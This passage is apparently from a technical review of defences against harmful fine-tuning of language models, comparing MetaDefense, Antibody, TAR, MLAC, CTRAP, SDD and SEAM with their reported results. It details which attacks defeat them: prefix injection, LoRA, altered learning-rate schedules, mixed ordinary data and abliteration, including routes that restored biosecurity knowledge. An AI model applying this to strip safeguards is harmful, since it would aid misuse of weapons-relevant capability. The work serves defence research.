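Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, varied only the number of epochs. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 900 examples from AGNews, a news-classification task, and 100 harmful examples. The harmful requests also told the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, a trick known as prefix injection. The defences had been trained only on plain harmful requests, without this instruction. With batches of ten, the attacks lasted 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, and the attack success rates (in per cent) were as follows.

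| | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 41.4 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| RepNoise | 64.6 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| Vaccine | 53.7 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Booster | 59.4 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| MetaDefense | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

After 20 epochs, models with the older defences already had harmfulness rates 12 to 23 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. Booster was therefore giving no protection that further training could weaken, although Jiang and Pan take the rising rates as evidence that longer fine-tuning weakens the older defences. The undefended model's rate rose the most, by 33 points compared with Booster's 12. By 100 epochs, the undefended model and the three older defences were within about five points of one another. The table therefore shows that prolonged training can erase differences between models, but it doesn't show how quickly a working version of Booster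 would fail.

The unfamiliar wording explains only part of the poor start. When Jiang and Pan attacked the same model for 20 epochs with plainly worded requests, Vaccine lowered the rate from 20.7% with no defence to 10.7%, but Booster still raised it, to 43.4%. On Llama-2-7B, by contrast, Booster cut the rate from 40.7% to 3.0% for plain requests and from 79.7% to 66.2% for prefix injection. Booster's settings may have suited the Qwen model badly. Huang and colleagues warn that the best values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ differ between tasks, and Jiang and Pan gave the Qwen model 5 epochs of safety training, compared with 20 for Llama.

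MetaDefense stays near 2% because it checks requests and answers while the model is in use. During safety training, the model learns to answer an added question about whether a request is harmful or harmless. After fine-tuning, the program that runs the model appends this question to every incoming request. If the model rates "harmful" as more probable, the program returns a refusal. Otherwise, the model starts to answer, and the program pauses it at intervals of up to 32 tokens to ask whether the partial answer is harmful. Fine-tuning on the attacker's data trains the model to comply with harmful requests, but the data contains no examples of the added question, which may be why the model could still classify requests correctly after 100 epochs.

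This protection depends on the provider controlling generation. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without asking the question, and the 2% figure doesn't measure how the model would then respond. Jiang and Pan developed the method for services and describe it as suitable wherever the provider both controls safety training and runs the model. It looks strong in that setting. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, it reduced the attack success rate from 54% to 1.5%.

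### Antibody: refusing after the simulated step

Antibody keeps Booster's one-step simulation and adds to it. Nguyen and colleagues want the released model to lie in a flat region of the harmful loss, so they penalise the difference between the harmful loss at the current weights and the lowest harmful loss within a distance of 0.1 of them. They estimate that minimum by taking one normalised step along the harmful gradient, which makes the penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}$, the same as Booster's.

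In place of Booster's constant $\lambda$, they use a weight that changes at each update:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; 5 - \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_s}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\}$$

If training on refusals already flattens the harmful loss, the two gradients point in similar directions and the weight falls below 5, but if it makes the loss steeper, the weight rises above 5. Adding this changing weight to Booster reduced the share of harmful answers after an attack mixed with AGNews data from 15.9% to 9.0%.

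The other addition concerns what the model does after the simulated step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta') = -\sum_{x} \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x;\ \theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - 0.1\,u$$

The sum runs over harmful requests $x$, so this term trains the model to keep refusing after one harmful step.

Gradient measurements agree with the first-order analysis. Before the attack began, harmful examples produced smaller gradients in a model trained with Antibody than in an undefended one. These gradients were also smaller than those from harmless examples. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small harmful gradients can add up over many updates, and that a defence fixed before fine-tuning may not withstand many steps.

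They therefore added a second stage, which runs during the customer's fine-tuning. For each example, it compares the probability of the supplied answer with that of a refusal, and gives less weight to examples where a refusal is relatively likely. Zloczower and colleagues note that this stage requires the provider to control the fine-tuning.

Most of Antibody's results come from the two stages together. After 20 epochs on 800 school mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples, the moderation model flagged 23.9% of the undefended model's answers. The flatness penalty alone reduced this to 13.0%, the reweighting to 4.4% and the refusal term to 1.2%. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the attack from 10 to 100 epochs. Antibody's score stayed below 10% throughout, while Booster's rose considerably. This is cleaner evidence of Booster's decay than the MetaDefense table. However, Antibody was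 tested with the reweighting switched on, so its result applies to a fine-tuning service and not to released weights.

Nguyen and colleagues ran one experiment that is closer to the open-weight case. They added the refusal term to Booster without the reweighting, then attacked Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs with different amounts of data, a fifth of it harmful. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful answers.

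| Examples | Attack steps (approx.) | Booster | Booster with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 1,900 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 3,100 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The refusal term helped in the attacks of about 1,300 and 1,900 steps, but made the model slightly more harmful in the two longest attacks. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the term is meant to keep the reweighting accurate, not to work alone. That is a fair defence of Antibody for fine-tuning services. It is less convincing for open weights, because the refusal term's benefit was gone by about 2,500 steps.

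## TAR: training against attacks of 64 steps

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates 64 attack steps, whereas Booster simulates one. Its developers also attacked the finished model for much longer than 64 steps, so TAR is a better test of whether a defence can withstand attacks longer than those it simulates. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of TAR for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One is meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests. The other, which has had most of the attention, is meant to stop the model from regaining expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

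In the knowledge version, the attacker tries to score highly on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test such knowledge indirectly. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model answers 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Tamirisa and colleagues measure capability with MMLU, a broad exam-style test, leaving out the subjects closest to the restricted field.

### One round of training

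TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard. The knowledge version uses Random Mapping, which gives each token a fixed random vector and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to align with those vectors. A normal prediction loss on other text protects the model's capability. Random Mapping alone lowers biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to 61.6% on average.

The model then goes through 750 rounds of further training, each of which has four stages:

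1. The program copies the current weights and picks one attacker from a small set. The six biosecurity attackers differ in their data and learning rate, and some train on harmless text before switching to hazardous text at a random point.
2. This attacker fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps.
3. At intervals along the path, for example every four steps, the program computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the attack is succeeding. It always uses the same batch of hazardous text, which the attacker doesn't train on, and adds each gradient to a running total.
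4. The program discards the copy and updates the original weights, using the accumulated gradient and the gradient of a retain loss on harmless text.

Over many rounds, this minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the simulated attackers. The retain loss is

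$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text $x$. The second keeps the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ close to those it had just after the initial safeguard. The two weights control the trade-off between resistance to attack and general ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 and left $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ at 1, average biosecurity accuracy after an attack fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but MMLU accuracy before any attack fell from 62.5% to 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model.

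Taking the loss along the path also saves work, because a 64-step attack contains shorter attacks of every length. Running a separate attack for each length from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 steps per round.

### The first-order shortcut and the cost of a longer horizon

To update the released weights $\theta_0$, the defender needs to know how changing them would affect the loss at the attacked weights $\theta_K$. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

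$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $t$. TAR replaces every bracket with the identity matrix $I$, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

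TAR treats the attack's total weight change as a constant. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, where the usual goal is to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

The brackets that TAR drops describe how the attack would respond to a change in the released weights. Suppose that $\eta H$ equals 0.05 in some direction throughout the attack. Each step then removes 5% of any shift the defender makes in that direction, so less than 4% is left after 64 steps. TAR's shortcut treats the whole shift as if it remained, so the error can grow with the number of attack steps.

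Computing the exact gradient, however, would take a lot of memory. One copy of eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so storing the model at all 64 steps would take about a terabyte. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The shortcut let them process the measured points one at a time, so memory use did not grow with the number of steps.

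Computing time still grows in proportion to the horizon. TAR runs 48,000 simulated attack steps over 750 rounds, and would need 3.75 million with a horizon of 5,000. The loss measurements take additional time. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 64 steps as a compromise between robustness and computing time.

### What the defender penalises

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, as in TAR's forerunner MLAC. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with it. The attacker's prediction error has no upper limit, so trying to maximise it can make training diverge. Even with a cap, the defended model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of the 64-step simulated attack but was low again by the later steps, so the defence protected only the beginning of the attack.

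For the knowledge version, they chose to maximise entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = -H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is highest when all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely, at $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. The prediction error is then also 11.76, whatever the correct token is. The aim is for the loss curve to stay flat and high, not just start higher. By the end of TAR training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks.

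A model that assigns every token the same probability writes gibberish. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps hazardous accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy is low too, which they regard as the attacker's problem. TAR's knowledge version therefore works partly by self-destruction, although TAR usually counts as an anchoring defence. This could also harm ordinary users whose training data overlaps with the restricted field. Fine-tuning on economics text caused no such harm. It raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left biosecurity accuracy at 30.1%.

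For the refusal version, gibberish is not the goal. The simulated attacker trains on harmful answers, and the defender applies a loss from direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

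Here $y_r$ is a refusal, $y_h$ a harmful answer, $\theta'$ the attacked weights and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is low if the attacked model favours the refusal more strongly than the original model does. After 100 rounds of training, the model almost always preferred refusals throughout the simulated attacks.

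Little of this carried over to real attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model for ten epochs, or 170 to 340 steps, on 541 harmful conversations from a different data set. The attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Even before fine-tuning, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded 31.4% of the time on the defended model, compared with 14.7% on the original. The fine-tuning attacks were longer than the simulated ones and also used new data, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

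### Resistance beyond 64 steps

The knowledge version resisted attack for much longer. In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. The same attack recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps from a model treated with LLMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps with hazardous text that the defence had not used. Each increase in the length of the inner loop kept the loss high for longer and at a higher level. They conclude that a defender can gain robustness by using more computation. This is direct evidence that simulating a longer attack helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because a longer inner loop also gives the defender more points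 at which to measure the loss. With one measurement every four steps, an inner loop of 8 steps provides two per round and one of 64 steps provides sixteen. Tamirisa and colleagues also don't mention repeating the comparison with different random seeds, and the choice of seed later turned out to matter a great deal at 1,000 steps.

### Why "thousands" of steps became "hundreds"

In the 2024 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and their introduction mentioned attacks of up to 5,000 steps. When they published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract and reduced their example of a reasonable attack budget from between 1,000 and 5,000 steps to 500.

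Tamirisa and colleagues do not comment on the change of wording, but an appendix to their revised preprint makes the reason fairly clear. Qi and colleagues' study of the durability of safeguards had found that TAR's results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a data-loading component, which had replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used only data orders that the simulated attackers had already used. After fixing the fault, they ran one 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The loss stayed on its plateau for 500 steps in every run, but after that the runs varied.

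They had also found that the harmless text used for the retain loss contained a good deal of material from the restricted field, so the defence had been preserving some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. In October 2024 they released a retrained biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, through the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024).

The revised results cover 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, each repeated with three seeds. All ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table groups them by how else they differed from the simulated attacks.

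| Other difference from the simulated attacks | Number of attacks | Biosecurity accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25 |
| Data, or order of the data sets | 6 | 24–30 |
| Batch size | 4 | 24–28 |
| Optimiser | 6 | 24–44 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 4 | 25–53 |
| Learning rate outside the simulated range | 2 | 60–61 |
| LoRA instead of full-parameter training | 2 | 62–68 |

The average across the 26 attacks is 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods of suppressing knowledge. Qi and colleagues point out that averages are a poor summary because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. LoRA was the most effective attack method, but only two of the 26 attacks used it, so it hardly affects the average.

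### Retests at a fixed length

Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps in each of their own experiments, so their results show the effect of changing the attack without changing its length.

Qi and colleagues first varied the random seed, running three attacks five times each on TAR-Bio-v2 with the developers' code. Tamirisa and colleagues had originally reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60% accuracy.

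Attacks also generally succeeded more often and more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a standard one from Hugging Face. When they changed the learning-rate schedule, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, using no more steps than the published attacks and about the same amount of computation.

Qi and colleagues looked at the loss curves to find out why. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were enormous at the start and the loss jumped within the first few steps. They suspect that these early updates are large enough to break the model. With the new schedule, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

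If they are right, the attack in the original 1,000-step test may have wrecked the model in its first few steps, leaving the attacker to spend the rest of the run trying to repair it. The long plateau would then not show that the defence was still resisting the attack at step 900. This would fit the low general accuracy of the attacked models and explain how a 64-step simulation could protect against an attack many times longer. It would also mean that the protection depends on the attacker making those damaging early updates.

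Fine-tuning TAR-Bio-v2 only on harmless text, under the new schedule, also restored much of its biosecurity accuracy. That text should not have taught the model the missing knowledge, so the model had probably kept that knowledge in some form. In the developers' 500-step attacks with harmless text, accuracy had stayed at 24%, but those attacks differed from this one in both length and schedule.

RepNoise, which simulates no attack, failed in a similar way. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, or 2,500 steps. In the retests, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples for about 50 steps restored much of the model's tendency to answer such questions, although each step used a larger batch. Qi and colleagues also found that 75% of the developers' test questions appeared in the data used for training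 and attack. When they used separate data, the model with RepNoise did no better than the undefended one.

Some of TAR's weaknesses appeared without any fine-tuning. The first public biosecurity model scored 24% on WMDP when Qi and colleagues gave it the bare questions. When they put the questions into Llama 3's chat format and took its answers from its full replies, it scored over 45%. TAR-Bio-v2 stayed close to chance in every format they tried.

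TAR-Bio-v2 often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Compared with the original model, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its success rate on programming tasks fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so the developers' main capability test did not reveal most of the damage. On a general test of refusals, the model complied with 32.2% of harmful requests, compared with 22.2% for the original.

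Zhang (2025), in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR made models more resistant than they were without safeguards. The thesis also found random variation, with the same attack succeeding from one initialisation and failing from another. An attacker who fails can try again, so if an attack worked in one run out of five, ten independent runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The attack budget should then include all ten runs, and a tester who reports only the average run will overstate the protection.

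### Longer attacks and different attacks

A defence trained on simulated attacks can fail because the real attack is longer or because it is of a different kind. Most of the evidence on TAR points to a difference in kind. Attacks of 500 steps that differed from the simulated ones only in length left the model's accuracy at chance, while LoRA attacks of the same length restored most of the lost accuracy. In the retests, an attack also succeeded after a change of schedule that did not make it longer.

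Tamirisa and colleagues found that an earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence, with biosecurity accuracy reaching 58.7% after 500 steps. When they added 64-step attacks of this general type to the simulation, accuracy after the 500-step attacks fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The simulated attacks were 64 steps long both before and after the change, so the improvement came from simulating a wider range of attacks.

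There is less evidence about attack length. In the five repeated runs, which varied only the order of the data, the protection was reliable up to 500 steps but not up to 1,000. The comparison of inner loops also suggests that resistance lasts longer when TAR simulates more steps during training. The number of simulated steps is not a hard limit, since TAR held for about eight times that many when the attack was otherwise familiar. But none of the corrected results extends beyond 1,000 steps, so they don't support the original claim about 5,000.

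Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way, by adding more kinds of attack to the simulation. This may well be a better use of computation than doubling the number of steps in each simulated attack, but the defender still has to think of each kind of attack before releasing the model.

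## Self-destructing models: making longer training damage the model

An anchoring defence has to hold for as long as the attacker keeps training. A self-destructing model would instead lose some capability with each harmful training step, so a longer attack would produce a worse model, and the defender wouldn't have to guess in advance how much training the attacker will do. TAR's knowledge version seems to work partly in this way, and a few other defences make it their main aim.

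However, the attacker can easily limit the damage. They can save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. If the model collapses, they can return to the released weights and try gentler settings. A self-destruction defence therefore succeeds only if the model is never both harmful and capable during the attack, and final scores alone are not enough to establish this.

### MLAC and the origin of the idea

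The term goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than an untrained network. They measured the attacker's advantage as

$$\max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

where $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, $f$ is the attacker's training procedure, $M$ is performance on the harmful task and $\theta^r$ is a network with random weights. If the difference is zero or less, downloading the model has not helped the attacker.

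Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps. An outer training loop then changes the released model to raise the loss on the harmful task throughout those steps, while keeping the loss on a permitted task low. MLAC also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and final prediction layer, so that the attack gets stronger as the defence improves.

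The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies in which the researchers had replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their". The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. With every amount of data tested, the protected model learned the blocked task about as poorly as an untrained network. Sixteen simulated steps were enough to achieve this, while a version with no simulated steps had no apparent effect.

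This was an early sign that protection can outlast the defence horizon, but it is mainly of historical interest now. The model was tiny and the task was a choice between two labels. Henderson and colleagues tested whether the defence raised the amount of data an attacker needs, and left computation for later work. Although the paper uses the term "self-destructing", MLAC is an anchoring defence because it tries to block one task without damaging the rest of the model.

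### Preparing the model to collapse

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested two defences that try to remove harmful knowledge. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples, and after 400 steps the harmful loss was about as low as without a defence. They concluded that a capable model can learn the harmful task again, so a defence has to attack its general ability to learn and use language, which CTRAP sets out to do.

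CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to fail on ordinary dialogue. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big)$$

where the collapse loss is the average of $-\log p(e \mid \text{preceding text})$ over all positions in the dialogue, and $e$ is a fixed token such as "error". This loss is low when the model predicts "error" whatever came before. The released model should therefore behave normally, but start repeating "error" once someone trains it on harmful data. The hope is that later attack steps will continue the collapse.

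In the main test, Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma-2-9B with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, using 100 to 500 harmful examples in batches of ten. The attacks lasted 200 to 1,000 steps. The share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful rose from 7.1% to 65.5% without a defence. With CTRAP, it stayed below 3% up to 600 steps, then rose to 7.2% at 800 and 11.3% at 1,000. That is a large reduction, but the late rise is unexpected if the collapse deepens with training. The longer attacks also used more distinct examples, so duration may not be the only cause of the rise.

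They also plotted the harmful loss and the collapse loss during fine-tuning, which is a step towards tracking both sides of the trade-off. But the plot is hard to interpret. By their formula, the collapse loss should fall as the model collapses, yet they report that it rises sharply and treat this as evidence that the trap has worked. They may have plotted it with the opposite sign. Capability scores for the attacked models would have shown whether they had collapsed, but the main results include only harmfulness scores.

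In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) prepare the model for collapse without simulating an attack. They pair about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program compares each request with its answer and picks a new answer if their meanings are too similar. They then train the model on these pairs for 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

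An attacker who trains this model on harmful answers makes its existing answers less probable. Since those answers are fluent and informative, Chen and colleagues expect the model to lose its general ability to write good answers. It isn't clear that this follows, because the attack lowers the probability of good answers to harmful requests, and the model could in principle learn to treat those requests differently while still answering ordinary ones well. They prove only that capability falls under some conditions in a simplified mathematical model.

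The attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat used 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The undefended model gave maximally harmful answers to between 50% and 80% of test requests, while the model with SDD gave none. SDD was less effective on the pretrained-only Llama-2-7B, where 15% to 21% of answers were maximally harmful, compared with 43% to 57% without it.

After an attack, the defended chat model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. These drops are consistent with self-destruction, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much capability an undefended model loses under the same attack. They also give only final scores, without the number of epochs or the learning rate, so their results don't show what happens as training continues. Zloczower and colleagues later measured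 both harmfulness and capability during longer attacks on CTRAP and SDD.

### Setting the gradients against each other

SEAM tries to make harmful training and ordinary training pull the weights in opposite directions. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, define a self-destruction loss as the cosine similarity of two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_h(\theta)\cdot g_c(\theta)}{\lVert g_h(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert g_c(\theta)\rVert}$$

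Here $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_c$ is the gradient on ordinary ones. The value is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The defender's training pushes it towards −1.

The full objective has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$$

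with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ by default. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the harmful loss before release, so that the attacker needs more steps to bring it down again and each of those steps does further damage. An anchoring defence uses this kind of delay to make the attack expensive, but SEAM also uses it to make the attack more destructive.

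The exact gradient of the cosine similarity involves second derivatives. Wang and colleagues estimate these derivatives by measuring how each gradient changes when the weights move slightly. Even so, the self-destruction term roughly triples the training time. The term does seem to cause the collapse. When they made $\beta$ a hundred times smaller, one attack that had ruined the model at the original setting left it harmful and capable.

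Their standard attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score as a percentage, and capability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. Before the attack, both models scored about 51% on capability. The figures are averages over 20 random seeds.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
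|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The undefended model kept its capability under the same attacks, so the damage came from the defence. A longer attack also made things worse for the attacker, as Wang and colleagues found when they lowered the learning rate and trained the SEAM model for up to 50,000 steps:

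| Learning rate | Attack steps | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

This is the best evidence in the original papers that self-destruction can make longer training work against the attacker. Learning rate and duration look roughly interchangeable. Training for 12,500 steps at the lower rate and for 2,500 steps at the higher rate gives the same product of rate and steps, and the results differ by at most 1.3 points on both measures. But each learning rate was tested at only three lengths, which gives a very coarse picture of how the results change with duration. At the lower rate, harmfulness rose before it fell to zero, and it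 could have peaked anywhere between 2,500 and 50,000 steps.

The results on newer models are more mixed. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% while its capability is above 30%. By that rule, the 250-step attack compromised Llama-3.2-3B at one learning rate, with harmfulness of 17.5% and capability of 40.4%. It also compromised Llama-3.1-8B at another learning rate, with harmfulness of 12.6% and capability of 35.5%. Both models were still far less harmful than the undefended versions, which scored about 78% for harmfulness.

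### Why opposed gradients may not stay opposed

SEAM's loss compares the gradients at the current weights, and the attacker's training then moves those weights. An invented model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose its harmful loss and capability loss are

$$h(x,y) = (x-1)^2 + (y-x)^2, \qquad c(x,y) = 1 + x(1-y)$$

and the defender releases it at $x = y = 0$. The harmful gradient there is $(-2, 0)$ and the capability gradient is $(1, 0)$, so they are exactly opposed. Raising $x$ lowers the harmful loss but damages capability. Once $x$ has grown, though, raising $y$ lowers both losses. The attacker now runs gradient descent on the harmful loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.1.

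| Attack steps | Harmful loss | Capability loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.20 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.40 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 0.84 |

A tester who stopped after five steps would see a 40% rise in capability loss and might conclude that the trap was working. From step 6, the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and further harmful training repairs the model. By step 50, the attacker has almost eliminated the harmful loss and recovered nearly all of the capability without using any ordinary examples.

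A real language model does not necessarily behave like this, and the 50,000-step runs suggest that Llama-2 with SEAM does not when the attacker uses only harmful data. But Wang and colleagues plotted the opposed gradients only for the released model. They would also have to measure the gradients during the attack to find out whether the opposition lasts.

### Adding ordinary data

The attacker also wants a capable model, so they may mix ordinary examples into the harmful data to preserve capability during the attack, or train on them afterwards to restore it. There is some mathematical reason to expect this to work, because unless the gradients of the two losses are exactly opposed, some sufficiently small step lowers both. With a cosine similarity of −0.9, such steps still exist but make less progress.

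Wang and colleagues tested this objection by mixing harmful and ordinary examples in 250-step attacks on Llama-2. When a fifth of the data was harmful, harmfulness reached 76.6% without a defence and 9.5% with SEAM, a large difference that they present as evidence of robustness. But the SEAM model's capability was 50.8%, almost exactly what it had been before the attack. The ordinary data had prevented the self-destruction, and the model stayed fairly harmless because it resisted the attack, as an anchored model would. A longer attack of this kind might therefore not reduce capability at all, and the tests don't show how long the resistance would last.

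In a second test, they kept the harmful data but added a term to the attacker's loss that rewarded good performance on ordinary examples. As they increased the term's weight, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Here too, harmfulness remained just below their 10% threshold after 250 steps.

Repairing a model after it has collapsed looks much harder. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples, or about 62,500 steps, using ordinary data, harmful data or an equal mixture. Its capability never rose above 25.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original model. This matters less because the attacker still has the released weights and can start again, trying to preserve capability from the first step.

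The other two papers provide less evidence on the objection. Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a film-review data set and found that CTRAP kept the share of harmful answers at or below 3.3%, even when a quarter of the data was harmful. They don't report whether those models had collapsed or were resisting the harmful training. Chen and colleagues tested harmful and ordinary data separately but not together.

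An attacker can also avoid harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a form of abliteration, which removes refusals without the training steps that trigger the collapse. It succeeded on 98% of requests with SEAM and 99% without it. Further training on 500 more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. They leave it to future research to study attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capability.

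## Six defences tested over three epochs of attack

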